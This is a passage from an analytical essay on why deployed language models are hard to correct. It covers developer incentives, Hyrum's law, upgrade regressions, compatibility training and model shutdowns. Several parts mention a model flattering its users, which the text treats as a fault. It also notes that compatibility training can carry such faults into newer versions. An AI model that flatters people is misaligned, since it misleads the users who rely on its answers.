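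The developer may reach a different answer because it doesn't bear all of either side of the calculation. Let h be its share of the harm, through compensation, lost customers or damage to its reputation. Let k be its share of the integration cost, through credits, technical support or operators who leave rather than adapt. The developer gains from the fix only if

hH > E + kcN.

Suppose it bears 30% of the harm and 40% of the integration cost. It saves $3.6 million by making the fix, however many integrations there are, but its own cost rises from $1.2 million to $5 million:

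| Integrations | Full cost ($ million) | Harm prevented ($ million) | Developer's cost ($ million) | Developer's saving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 12 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,300 | 7.5 | 12 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 2,200 | 12 | 12 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The developer makes the fix while there are fewer than 1,300 integrations. Between 1,300 and 2,200, the fix would still do more good than it costs, but the developer would lose money by making it, even if no operator threatens to leave. Operators who do threaten to leave increase the developer's share of the integration cost, so the developer stops making the fix at some number of integrations below 1,300.

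With 2,000 integrations, the developer would make the fix if it bore more than about 42% of the harm or if adapting each integration cost less than $3,250. Liability law mainly affects the developer's share of the harm, while better testing and compatibility affect the cost of adapting integrations.

The example holds the harm constant to isolate the effect of rising costs, but a fault may do more damage as more businesses use the model. Suppose the harm is $6,000 per integration, which again makes $12 million with 2,000 integrations. The fix is worthwhile overall once there are more than 1,000 integrations, but the developer never gains from making it, because it saves $1,800 per integration and pays $2,000. Even if the harm grows, the developer has no more reason to make the fix if its costs grow faster than its share of the harm.

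A developer can also make corrections that aren't worth their full cost. With 2,500 integrations, a correction costs $13.5 million in total, more than the harm it prevents. If the developer bears only 10% of the integration cost, it pays $2.25 million to save $3.6 million and goes ahead. Operators who resist would then be blocking a wasteful correction, so their leverage can sometimes lead to a better decision.

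### Collingridge's dilemma

Faults are easiest to correct early, when developers may not yet know about them. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described this problem in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

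The illustrative fix shows how both halves of the dilemma can leave a developer with no self-interested reason to act at any point, even if it judges its interests correctly. Suppose that when there are 100 integrations, engineers see only a 10% chance that the fault is real. The expected harm is $1.2 million, less than the fix's full cost of $1.5 million, so waiting is reasonable even when everyone's interests are counted. The developer's own expected saving is only $360,000. A year later, the fault is certain and there are 2,000 integrations. The fix is now worthwhile overall, but not for the developer.

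Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its *control cost*, as Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His case studies included nuclear power, high-rise buildings and the American space shuttle, which were expensive to alter because of their size and specialised equipment. By contrast, a developer can replace a model on its own servers within a day or so if it has a good version ready, and the control cost comes largely from what other people have built or learned around the model. By Wu's count, people had 451 days to do this with GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default, but they had less than a week with the faulty April 2025 update.

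Resistance from people, as well as cost, can make a system hard to correct. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users accustomed to a technology may not accept a late change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct efforts to control it. Such groups can make a correction politically difficult even if its technical cost has hardly changed.

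Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several options open, choosing technologies with low fixed costs when control costs are unknown, and making errors quick to find and cheap to repair. He also wanted people to keep scrutinising well-established technologies. For a deployed model, this would mean looking for faults most intensively while few people depend on it, and limiting how quickly that number grows until the developer has learned more.

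### People outside the bargain

Economists often assume that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement, but this efficiency covers only the people who take part. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that voluntary trade is sure to be efficient only under demanding conditions, one of which is that people can also trade the effects on third parties. Their definition of an aligned system includes the interests of its designer, its user and others it affects.

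Suppose a chatbot's fault does $12 million of harm to people who don't use it. The developer expects to pay $3 million of this in compensation, which it would save by correcting the fault. But the chatbot's users value the faulty behaviour at $4 million, and they agree to pay an extra $3.5 million in subscriptions if the developer doesn't correct it.

| Party | Effect of leaving the fault in place |
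|---|---|
| Developer | Gains $0.5 million ($3.5 million in subscriptions, less $3 million in compensation) |
| Users | Gain $0.5 million ($4 million in value, less $3.5 million in subscriptions) |
| Third parties | Lose $9 million ($12 million in harm, less $3 million in compensation) |
| Everyone together | Lose $8 million |

Both parties to the bargain are better off, so neither has a reason to reopen it. They may not even need to negotiate, since users can threaten to cancel and the developer can decide that keeping them is worth more than avoiding the lawsuits. Making it easier for users and the developer to bargain would not help people outside the bargain, who may be too scattered to organise or may not know that the chatbot played a part in what happened to them.

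One response is to give third parties a say, but it is hard to decide who should have one. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the affected people in advance or how to ensure that they have influence. Collingridge favoured learning by trial and error among groups that share power, each with a veto. A veto could protect third parties if it applied to releasing a system, but if it applied to correcting one, users attached to the system could use it to preserve the harm.

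Liability avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require every affected person to join the negotiation. If the developer in this example had to pay the full $12 million, the users' $3.5 million would not persuade it to keep the fault. But to impose full liability, a court would need evidence that the system caused the harm.

### When resistance deserves a hearing

People who oppose a correction are sometimes right. They may have found a use for the model that the developer never tested, or the new version may remove something valuable along with the fault. In the example with 2,000 integrations, the fix is worth $1 million more than it costs. If it also destroyed $2 million of legitimate value to users, it would do more harm than good, and the developer should look for a narrower fix.

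Complaints are useful because they can explain what has gone wrong. The social-policy scholar Rudolf Klein, in *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, noted that when customers leave, a company may not know why. He called complaint, or "voice", "rich in information", and added that it stops an organisation from taking the easy course of losing its most demanding customers. An operator that reports which tasks have failed gives the developer much more information than one that cancels its account without explanation.

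The GPT-4o posts contained some information of this kind. Wu found that in 28% of the posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, users said there was no equivalent alternative, and in 31% they cited its style or the quality of its responses. Wu concludes that developers should include users' experience when they evaluate a change. The posts show what committed supporters valued, but they came from people who had chosen to campaign, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how many other users felt the same way or how much harm the model was doing.

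A developer can therefore learn more from people's reasons for objecting than from how much they protest. A complaint that a new version gives wrong answers, or has become useless for a legitimate task, is evidence against that version. If people object that it no longer flatters them, the correction may be working as intended, though the loss can still be real to them. A developer can often find out which kind of objection it faces by restoring the feature people valued without restoring the fault. If most of the opposition then disappears, the first correction was probably too broad.

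## Hyrum's law and why fixing a model breaks software built on it

An operator may oppose a correction even if it does not want to keep the fault, because its product may depend on other model behaviour that the correction also changes, such as the length of the answers or the punctuation around them. Software engineers had already encountered this problem in ordinary programs and named it *Hyrum's law*.

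### Hyrum's law in ordinary software

Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, changed code that many of the company's other programs relied on, and found that even the simplest change could make some distant system fail. He concluded that once an API has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever is promised in the documentation. Titus Winters named this Hyrum's law.

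Google's book about how it builds software illustrates the law with the hash table, a common way for programs to store collections of items. A program that stores "apple", "banana" and "carrot" may get them back in a different order. That order is a side effect of how the table works, and experts advise against relying on it, but some programs do. Engineers later had good reasons to change the order, including an attack called hash flooding, in which someone overloads a server by sending it items that make its hash tables slow. Making the tables less predictable hinders the attack but also breaks any program that relied on the old order.

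Some programming languages now shuffle the order on purpose so that nobody can depend on it. This has not fully worked, because some programs use the shuffled order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

Warnings don't solve the problem either. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, by eaftan, points out that clients rely on such details despite prominent notices telling them not to. They then complain when something breaks. Feathers observes in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users can in this way force a provider to keep *backward compatibility* it does not want. A new version is backward compatible if whatever worked with the old one still works. Engineers call it "bug-for-bug compatibility" when a new version has to reproduce even the old one's mistakes.

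### Why language models are an extreme case

Documentation for an ordinary API usually separates promised behaviour from incidental behaviour, but a language model has no comparable dividing line. OpenAI's Model Spec covers general conduct, but an operator may also depend on the length of the answers or whether they begin with a greeting. Commey (2026) notes in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that even the people using a model often have only implicit standards for a good answer, and that a concise reply may suit one task and be inadequate for another.

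*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) describes a behaviour that an operator could easily have mistaken for a fixed feature. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus removed the tests from code in the programming language Rust. The next version, Opus 4.6, kept all 28 of them. All four models could write correct Rust. If a company's software added its own tests afterwards, it might have worked well with the first three versions and produced duplicate tests after the upgrade.

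Operators also tune their prompts to one model's quirks, often by trial and error, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In one of Commey's experiments, a small open model had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them properly. It passed 26 of 30 tests with the original prompt, but only 9 after Commey added commonly recommended generic rules. A prompt tuned to one model in this way may work badly with the next.

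Software that uses a model's answers can be even less tolerant of changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and asked for code only. The share of answers that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had usually put triple quotation marks around the code, probably so that it would display neatly in a chat window. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The model had become better at programming, but software that ran its answers directly would have stopped working.

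Operators also have trouble telling when a model has changed. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single failure may be chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that changes a provider makes without renaming the model can cause it to refuse requests it used to accept or produce output that other software cannot read. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), a study that asked chatbots the same questions every day, reports that Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5.

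Models differ from ordinary software mainly because one round of training alters many behaviours at once. An engineer can change the order of a hash table without changing the rest of the program. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 became safer in some respects between March and June 2023. The share of a set of sensitive questions that it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and the success rate of a well-known trick for evading its restrictions fell from 78% to 31%. Over the same period, the share of questions it answered in an opinion survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. It also almost entirely stopped following an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets, because it capitalised the first letter. The study cannot show whether the safety training caused the other changes.

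### A customer-service example

Suppose an online retailer uses a model to handle 1,000 refund requests a day, of which 800 are valid. The model ends each reply to the customer with either "Decision: refund" or "Decision: refuse", which the retailer's software reads before it pays anyone. The model tends to give people whatever they ask for. The retailer noticed this during testing and added an instruction to treat every claim with suspicion. With that instruction, the system pays 780 of the valid claims and wrongly pays 40 of the 200 invalid ones.

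The developer then retrains the model to be less compliant. The stern instruction is no longer needed, but the model still follows it and so rejects some valid claims. The model also qualifies its statements more carefully, and sometimes writes "Decision: refund, subject to checking the delivery date", which the retailer's software doesn't recognise, so the software sends the case to staff.

| | Valid claims paid (of 800) | Invalid claims refused (of 200) | Decisions the software cannot read | Correct automatic decisions |
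|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 780 | 160 | 0 | 940 |
| Corrected model, nothing else changed | 700 | 185 | 60 | 885 |
| Corrected model, new prompt and software | 785 | 190 | 0 | 975 |

The correction works as the developer intended, reducing wrongly paid claims from 40 a day to 5. But the retailer's correct decisions fall from 940 to 885, and its staff have 60 extra cases to handle. The retailer will probably stay on the old snapshot if it can. It would do better with the corrected model than with the faulty one, but only after paying to rewrite and retest its system, and it cannot be sure of the result beforehand.

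The stern instruction is an unusual relationship-specific investment because it was valuable only while the model had the fault. Another operator might depend on the fault more directly. For example, a subscription business might have found that customers were less likely to cancel after the model flattered them. Once the model was fixed, rewriting the prompt would recover the lost sales only if it brought back the flattery.

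### What changed in three GPT upgrades

To find out how often an upgrade breaks individual tasks, researchers have to separate real changes from ordinary variation between runs. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did this by asking every question 50 times. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions through OpenAI's API: 500 tested graduate-level knowledge, 100 were olympiad mathematics problems and 300 asked for text that met exact constraints. They compared the models across all three possible upgrades, including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol. They changed only the model's name in each request, as an operator would in the simplest possible upgrade.

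Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. They tested significance with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a difference would be by chance, and adjusted for the number of questions so that no more than about 5% of the changes they reported would be false alarms. If the old model answered a question correctly 45 times out of 50, a fall to 30 would normally count as a regression, but a fall to 40 would not, because it is only 10 percentage points.

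As a check, they shuffled the answers between the two models at random and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. The shuffling removed any real difference between the models, and the procedure reported no reliable changes.

| Upgrade | Task | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably improved | Questions reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
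| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison contained both improvements and regressions. When the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, performance still got reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. An operator whose product depended on tasks like those would have been right to complain about the upgrade, even though OpenAI could truthfully call it an improvement.

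Testing each question once would have been a poor way to identify regressions. When Xu and Wu picked one run at random for each model and question, 175 answers went from right to wrong across the nine comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and the single runs missed another 115 reliable regressions.

The instruction-following results also depended on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. Strict scoring required an answer to meet each constraint exactly, while loose scoring ignored certain surface differences in format. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. Out of 15,000 answers, the number with the wrong content barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534, while the number that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352. The upgrade would hardly have affected software that tolerated small variations in format.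 Such tolerance would not have helped with the fall in mathematics, where none of Sol's answers failed on format.

These percentages are probably too high for routine work. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since a question that every model always answers correctly cannot show a change. They also studied only general upgrades from a single company. A narrow correction might disturb fewer tasks, though the 2023 changes to GPT-4 are a reason not to assume so.

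### Old prompts, new models and attempts to predict regressions

Regressions can be much more common when an operator keeps a prompt written for an older model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models judge how well a passage answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human judgements. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. With a prompt called UMBRELA, which asks for a grade directly, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another.

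Yu and colleagues report that the newer model lost 28.0% of the older one's correct judgements. The true loss must be larger, because the fall in agreement alone equals more than a third of those judgements. The 28.0% is probably a share of all judgements, which would mean that the newer model lost nearly half of those the older one got right.

The same upgrade slightly improved the results with EXAM, a prompt that makes the model work through a list of questions about each passage. One update could therefore improve one operator's results and worsen another's, depending on their prompts. Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. With UMBRELA, the regression rate between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash was only 2.3%.

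An operator might cope better if it knew in advance which requests a new model would get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested several possible warning signs on pairs of openly available models. One was the new model's confidence in its answer. Others measured how far the two versions disagreed, for example by how much less likely the new model was than the old one to produce the old one's answer. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of disagreement helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. No measure was best for every update, and combining them rarely improved on the best single one.

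Sheng and Lu also outlined a system that sends risky requests back to the old model. The signals it uses to identify those requests require access to a model's internal calculations, which operators of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't have. And if the developer replaced the old model because of a fault, the same fault may affect any request sent back to it.

### Whether training for compatibility would preserve the fault

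A developer could instead train the new model to agree with the old one wherever the old one was right. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early version of this for systems that advise people on decisions. The paper showed that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together, since the update may not fit what the person has learned from using the old version. To reduce this problem, it proposed penalising the new model more during training for mistakes the old model did not make than for mistakes it did.

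This kind of compatibility trades off against accuracy, and it can slow the removal of old faults. Suppose the old model makes 100 mistakes on a test. One possible update removes 30 of them and adds 12 new ones, leaving 82. Another removes 20 and adds 4, leaving 84. The first is more accurate, but if training counts each new mistake double, the first has a penalty of 94 and the second 88, so training favours the second. The second update leaves ten more of the old mistakes, and those ten might include the fault the developer most wanted to remove.

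Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the idea to language models. Updating Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on a language-understanding test, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. They then trained a small add-on to the new model. The add-on learned from the ordinary new version wherever the model in training predicted the next word or fragment correctly, and from the old version wherever it didn't. This cut the share of answers that went from right to wrong to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The method achieved much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case it reduced accuracy.

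This training rule could preserve a fault, because it copies the old model without checking whether the old model was right. Echterhoff and colleagues partly intended this. They argue that if the new model cannot give a correct answer, it should at least repeat the old model's mistake, since users may have learned to work around it. The retailer with the stern instruction would benefit from that. They also warn that the method might pass on the old model's biases, a risk they did not test.

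A stricter method would protect only the answers that the old model got right, but someone has to decide which those are, and that is hard in conversation, though easy in arithmetic. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users in OpenAI's test preferred the more flattering version. A developer that judged correctness by their ratings would treat less flattery as a regression and train the model to keep flattering users.

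Protecting old behaviour can also make new behaviour harder to learn. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies systems that sort items into categories, and warns that protecting the old categories may leave a system undertrained on newly added ones. A correction often adds something like a new category, such as a kind of request that the model should now refuse.

A developer could reduce these risks by training for compatibility only on behaviour that the correction should leave alone. The developer might copy the old model's formats and its answers to routine tasks, and leave out every example that shows the fault. This should be feasible for a narrow fault, such as a wrong fact about a medicine. Flattery is much harder to separate because it can affect an answer on any subject, even one that is otherwise correct and properly formatted. OpenAI's trouble with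 goblin metaphors suggests that such a habit could easily survive.

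## What happens to applications when a model is shut down

An operator can avoid an upgrade's regressions by staying on an old snapshot, but only until the developer shuts that snapshot down. The operator then has to change its software or lose whatever depended on the model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date.

### How late operators migrate

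Kim searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for *commits*, which are saved changes to a program, each with a short description. The search combined the names of retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 public projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these commits to an official retirement, and used the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down to study timing.

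Of those 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown, but many were not migrations. Two graduate researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Some of the others updated a list of models or moved an application to the retired model. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim gave the early commits less weight.

If 72 of 100 commits are late and 28 are early, and 80% of the late ones and 45% of the early ones are genuine migrations, that leaves about 58 late migrations and 13 early ones. About 82% of the genuine migrations are therefore late. Kim's corrected estimate was also 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

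Only 9% of the late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones. Experience helped little. Among 85 projects that went through several retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although later delays were shorter. Some warnings may not reach the right person, because AI developers email the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor. Several programmers learned of a retirement from an error message.

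The researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. If 40% of the 82% were repairs, about a third of all migrations fixed something that had clearly broken. The true share could be higher, because programmers do not always mention a failure when they fix it.

In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the software hid the failure from its users. One application meant to identify animal breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

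The 82% estimate may not hold for all operators. Kim could see only public code, and businesses with private code may prepare better or worse. The evidence also depends on what programmers wrote in their messages. The search terms included "model_not_found", an error that typically appears once a model is gone, so the results probably overrepresent late migrations. But the search missed projects whose owners never fixed them.

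### How much code operators have to change

Most migrations were small, with a median of 14 added lines. The amount depended heavily on what the operator had built:

| Type of application | Commits | Median lines added | Late migrations (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 63 | 72% |
| Answers drawn from stored documents | 307 | 155 | 58% |
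| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 693 | 65% |

The figure for fine-tuned models is based on only 62 commits. In the smaller set that the researchers checked by hand, the medians for the three more complex types ranged from 224 to 411 lines.

Counting changed lines of code also leaves out the work of testing. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned a set of tests for the model's answers, so many operators may not have noticed regressions on individual tasks. A six-line migration can therefore lead to much more work later.

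Few operators had made the model easy to replace. In 94% of migrations, they had to edit the program itself rather than just a settings file. About 3% already used an abstraction layer, software that lets a program call several developers' models in the same way. Their fixes were fairly small, with a median of 20 lines, but 70% were still late.

### Notice periods and whether they help

OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for specialised variants, such as those for programming, compared with six for its main models. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and doesn't recommend them for essential business use. The exception for safety and compliance applies to all these periods.

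Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, usually about a year after release. These terms may not apply to operators who use Claude through another company's cloud service, since Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates.

Google promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models. For stable models, Google said in its May 2026 cloud policy that it would announce a retirement date once the next stable version was out, and would block new access a month before that date. In 2026 it began redirecting requests for some retired models to their successors. It did this with requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October, eight weeks after releasing the model. Redirection can keep an operator's software running, but on a model the operator has not tested.

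Kim found that operators with longer notice were less likely to migrate late. In the regression, doubling the notice reduced the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%. If 89% of migrations were late with 60 days' notice, this would predict about 76% with 120 days. The individual retirements varied much more than that calculation suggests:

| Retired model or service | Notice (days) | Late migrations (uncorrected) |
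|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 13% |

After correction, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late. The share was far lower for the Assistants API, a service for building chatbots and similar products, but this is partly because Kim collected the data only about a month after OpenAI shut the service down on 26 August 2026. Across all retirements, only 27% of late migrations had arrived within a month. If the Assistants API follows the same pattern, its late share will eventually rise to a little over a third, still far below Anthropic's. But operators also had to rewrite their software to leave the Assistants API, which may have made them plan ahead regardless of the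 notice period.

Although the regression uses thousands of commits, everyone who used a given model received the same notice, so Kim effectively had only 13 retirements to compare. Across those, the relationship fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The evidence suggests that a firm year of notice helps, but it gives little basis for judging whether six months is much better than two months.

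Longer notice also delays the correction of a faulty model. If most operators stay on the model until it stops working, the fault continues to affect people throughout the notice period. Six months may be reasonable for an ordinary retirement but far too long for a dangerous fault, which is presumably why OpenAI allows itself an exception for safety.

### OpenAI's shutdowns of October 2026 and January 2027

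On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a large group of older models on 23 October, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and the first snapshot of GPT-4o. OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier to choose the right model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted seventeen model names, six of them for fine-tuned models.

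The next group received half as much notice. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that the remaining main snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their "mini" versions, would leave the API on 14 January 2027. Operators had three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy on the same page is to give six. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no reason. Operators therefore cannot tell whether the company was using its safety exception or departing from its policy, which matters to a business deciding how urgently to move.

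The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token (the word or word fragment that developers charge for). But Luna reasons before it answers unless the operator changes that setting. According to Digital Matters, this reasoning can raise the total cost, slow the answers and break older software that lets the model call other programs.

### What happens to fine-tuned models

Operators who have fine-tuned a model have the most to lose in a shutdown. They have paid to train a private version on their own examples, perhaps thousands of correctly sorted invoices, and that version cannot run without the developer's base model. OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models.

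In November 2023, when OpenAI announced the end of an older GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot, it said that existing fine-tuned models built on it were "not affected". It said the same in August 2024 when it stopped new training on two other models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. The October 2026 shutdown covered fine-tuned versions of all three. OpenAI had not promised in the earlier notices to keep those models forever, but an operator could easily have taken the notices as a reason to keep investing.

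Retraining on a newer OpenAI model is not a general solution, because the company is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. The service stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. The GPT-4.1 models will shut down eight days later. Digital Matters concluded that operators with fine-tuned versions of these models would have no OpenAI base model to retrain on. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted.

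An operator can reuse part of its investment after a shutdown. Suppose it spent $40,000 collecting examples and $10,000 on training and testing. It could use the examples to train another developer's model, or an open model on its own servers, but it would have to pay for training and testing again. The $40,000 spent on examples is therefore much less specific to OpenAI than the $10,000 spent on training and testing.

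Shutting down fine-tuned models can also help with correction. Retraining a base model does not change the private versions that operators have already fine-tuned from it, so those versions keep any faults they inherited. Shutting them down along with the old base model removes the faults, but the operators lose their fine-tuning.

### A deadline that moved

In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed the shutdown date of Gemini 2.0 Flash as "Earliest February 2026". Google later told operators that the model would shut down on 31 March, then moved the date to 1 June. The change confused some operators, one of whom asked in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* whether the June date was an extension or a documentation error.

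Some operators had wanted more time. In the thread *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, one asked for another six to twelve months. This operator used the model to read documents and extract data, and reported 99% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 96.5% for a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model's output also cost about $2.50 per million tokens, compared with $0.40 for the older one. There is no evidence that this request caused the postponement.

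Kim used the postponement to test whether operators respond to deadlines. Migrations stayed fairly steady at 23 to 29 a week from February to July, falling modestly from 28.5 to 23.5 a week in the four weeks after the postponement became known. This shutdown produced no surge, unlike Anthropic's shutdowns with about 60 days' notice, three of which produced 25 times the usual number of fixes in the following week.

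Kim suggests that a movable shutdown date causes neither a rush beforehand nor a wave of failures afterwards, but cannot rule out that Google switched the model off gradually or that fewer projects relied on it. The models did stop abruptly for at least one operator, whose logs in *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* contain errors from both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite on 18 June. The weekly numbers may also be steady partly because the search kept only the first 200 to 300 results in each period, which could hide a surge. Kim warns that the Gemini retirement was the one most likely to exceed that limit.

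Gemini 2.5 is a clearer example of why changeable shutdown dates are a concern. Google first expected to shut down the Pro and Flash versions in June 2026 at the earliest. That spring, an operator pointed out in the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models* that the available successors were still previews, so keeping the old models longer made sense. Google removed the dates on 3 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. On 2 November, Google announced that it would redirect requests for both models from 1 December.

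An operator who hurried to meet the June date gained little, and one who relied on the absence of a date had 29 days to prepare. After this, operators could reasonably treat the next deadline as provisional. That does little harm if the retirement is routine, but they may also delay when a developer has set a firm date to remove a serious fault.

### The developer's power over dependent operators

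Operators bear most of the burden of a shutdown, but few switch developers in response. Of the 2,236 migrations for which Kim could identify the replacement, only 8% were to another developer's model. In another 16%, the operator added a second developer's model while continuing to use the first developer's. Operators who reported a failure were no more likely to switch developers than those who did not.

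Many operators may have been happy with the successor, so low switching does not prove that they felt trapped. The figure also counts projects rather than revenue, so losing one large customer could matter more to a developer than losing hundreds of the projects Kim studied. Where small operators are concerned, though, a developer has little commercial reason to fear a shutdown.

Suppose a developer saves $3 million in computing costs by giving 10,000 operators short notice, and each operator spends an extra $1,000 on urgent repairs, for a total of $10 million. If 8% of the operators leave as a result, and each had brought in $2,000 of profit, the developer loses $1.6 million. The developer still comes out $1.4 million ahead, even though the short notice cost the operators far more than it saved the developer.

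This imbalance affects corrections as well as retirements. In the earlier example of a $12 million fault, the developer bore 40% of the operators' costs and would therefore make the fix only if there were fewer than 1,300 integrations. If it bore 16%, as in the example above, it would make the fix with up to 3,250 integrations, even though the fix stops being worth its full cost at 2,200. When operators are small and scattered, the developer is therefore more likely to impose a change carelessly than to abandon a good one for fear of losing them.

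A developer can restrict access to a model without operators' agreement. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, saying it needed to "maintain sufficient capacity" for old and new applications. A business that had designed a product around Gemini 2.5 but had not yet used the models would have had to choose another model.

The redirection on 1 December also changed what existing customers paid. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, records that Google now handles requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash and charges that model's prices. Google gave no reason in the notice but warned of incompatible changes, so some redirected requests might still fail until the operator updated its code.

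Neither case is clearly hold-up. Google did not ask any operator for a concession in return for continued access, and a shortage of computing capacity is an ordinary reason to limit a service. Still, the operators were in the position that hold-up theory describes.

Redirection also weakens the protection a snapshot gives an operator. A developer that redirects requests can replace a faulty model without waiting for thousands of businesses to edit their code. Operators with more money may still be able to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI says that in some cases it may provide dedicated capacity, arranged through its sales team, for customers to keep using a retired model. Such a customer could keep using a faulty model after everyone else had lost access.

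## What users invest in a model and lose when it changes

An operator that loses a fine-tuned model can at least reuse the training examples, but a person who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year usually has less to take elsewhere. Much of what they have built up is a relationship-specific investment, meaning it is worth far more with that model than with any other.

Regular users learn how to phrase requests for a particular model, and some of the GPT-4o users in Lai's study had designed their working methods around its quirks. Users also build up a shared history with a model, confide in it and come to expect a particular character. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The history is much easier to move than the character, because users can paste old conversations into another chatbot or explain their circumstances again, though this takes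 effort and means trusting a second company with the same secrets.

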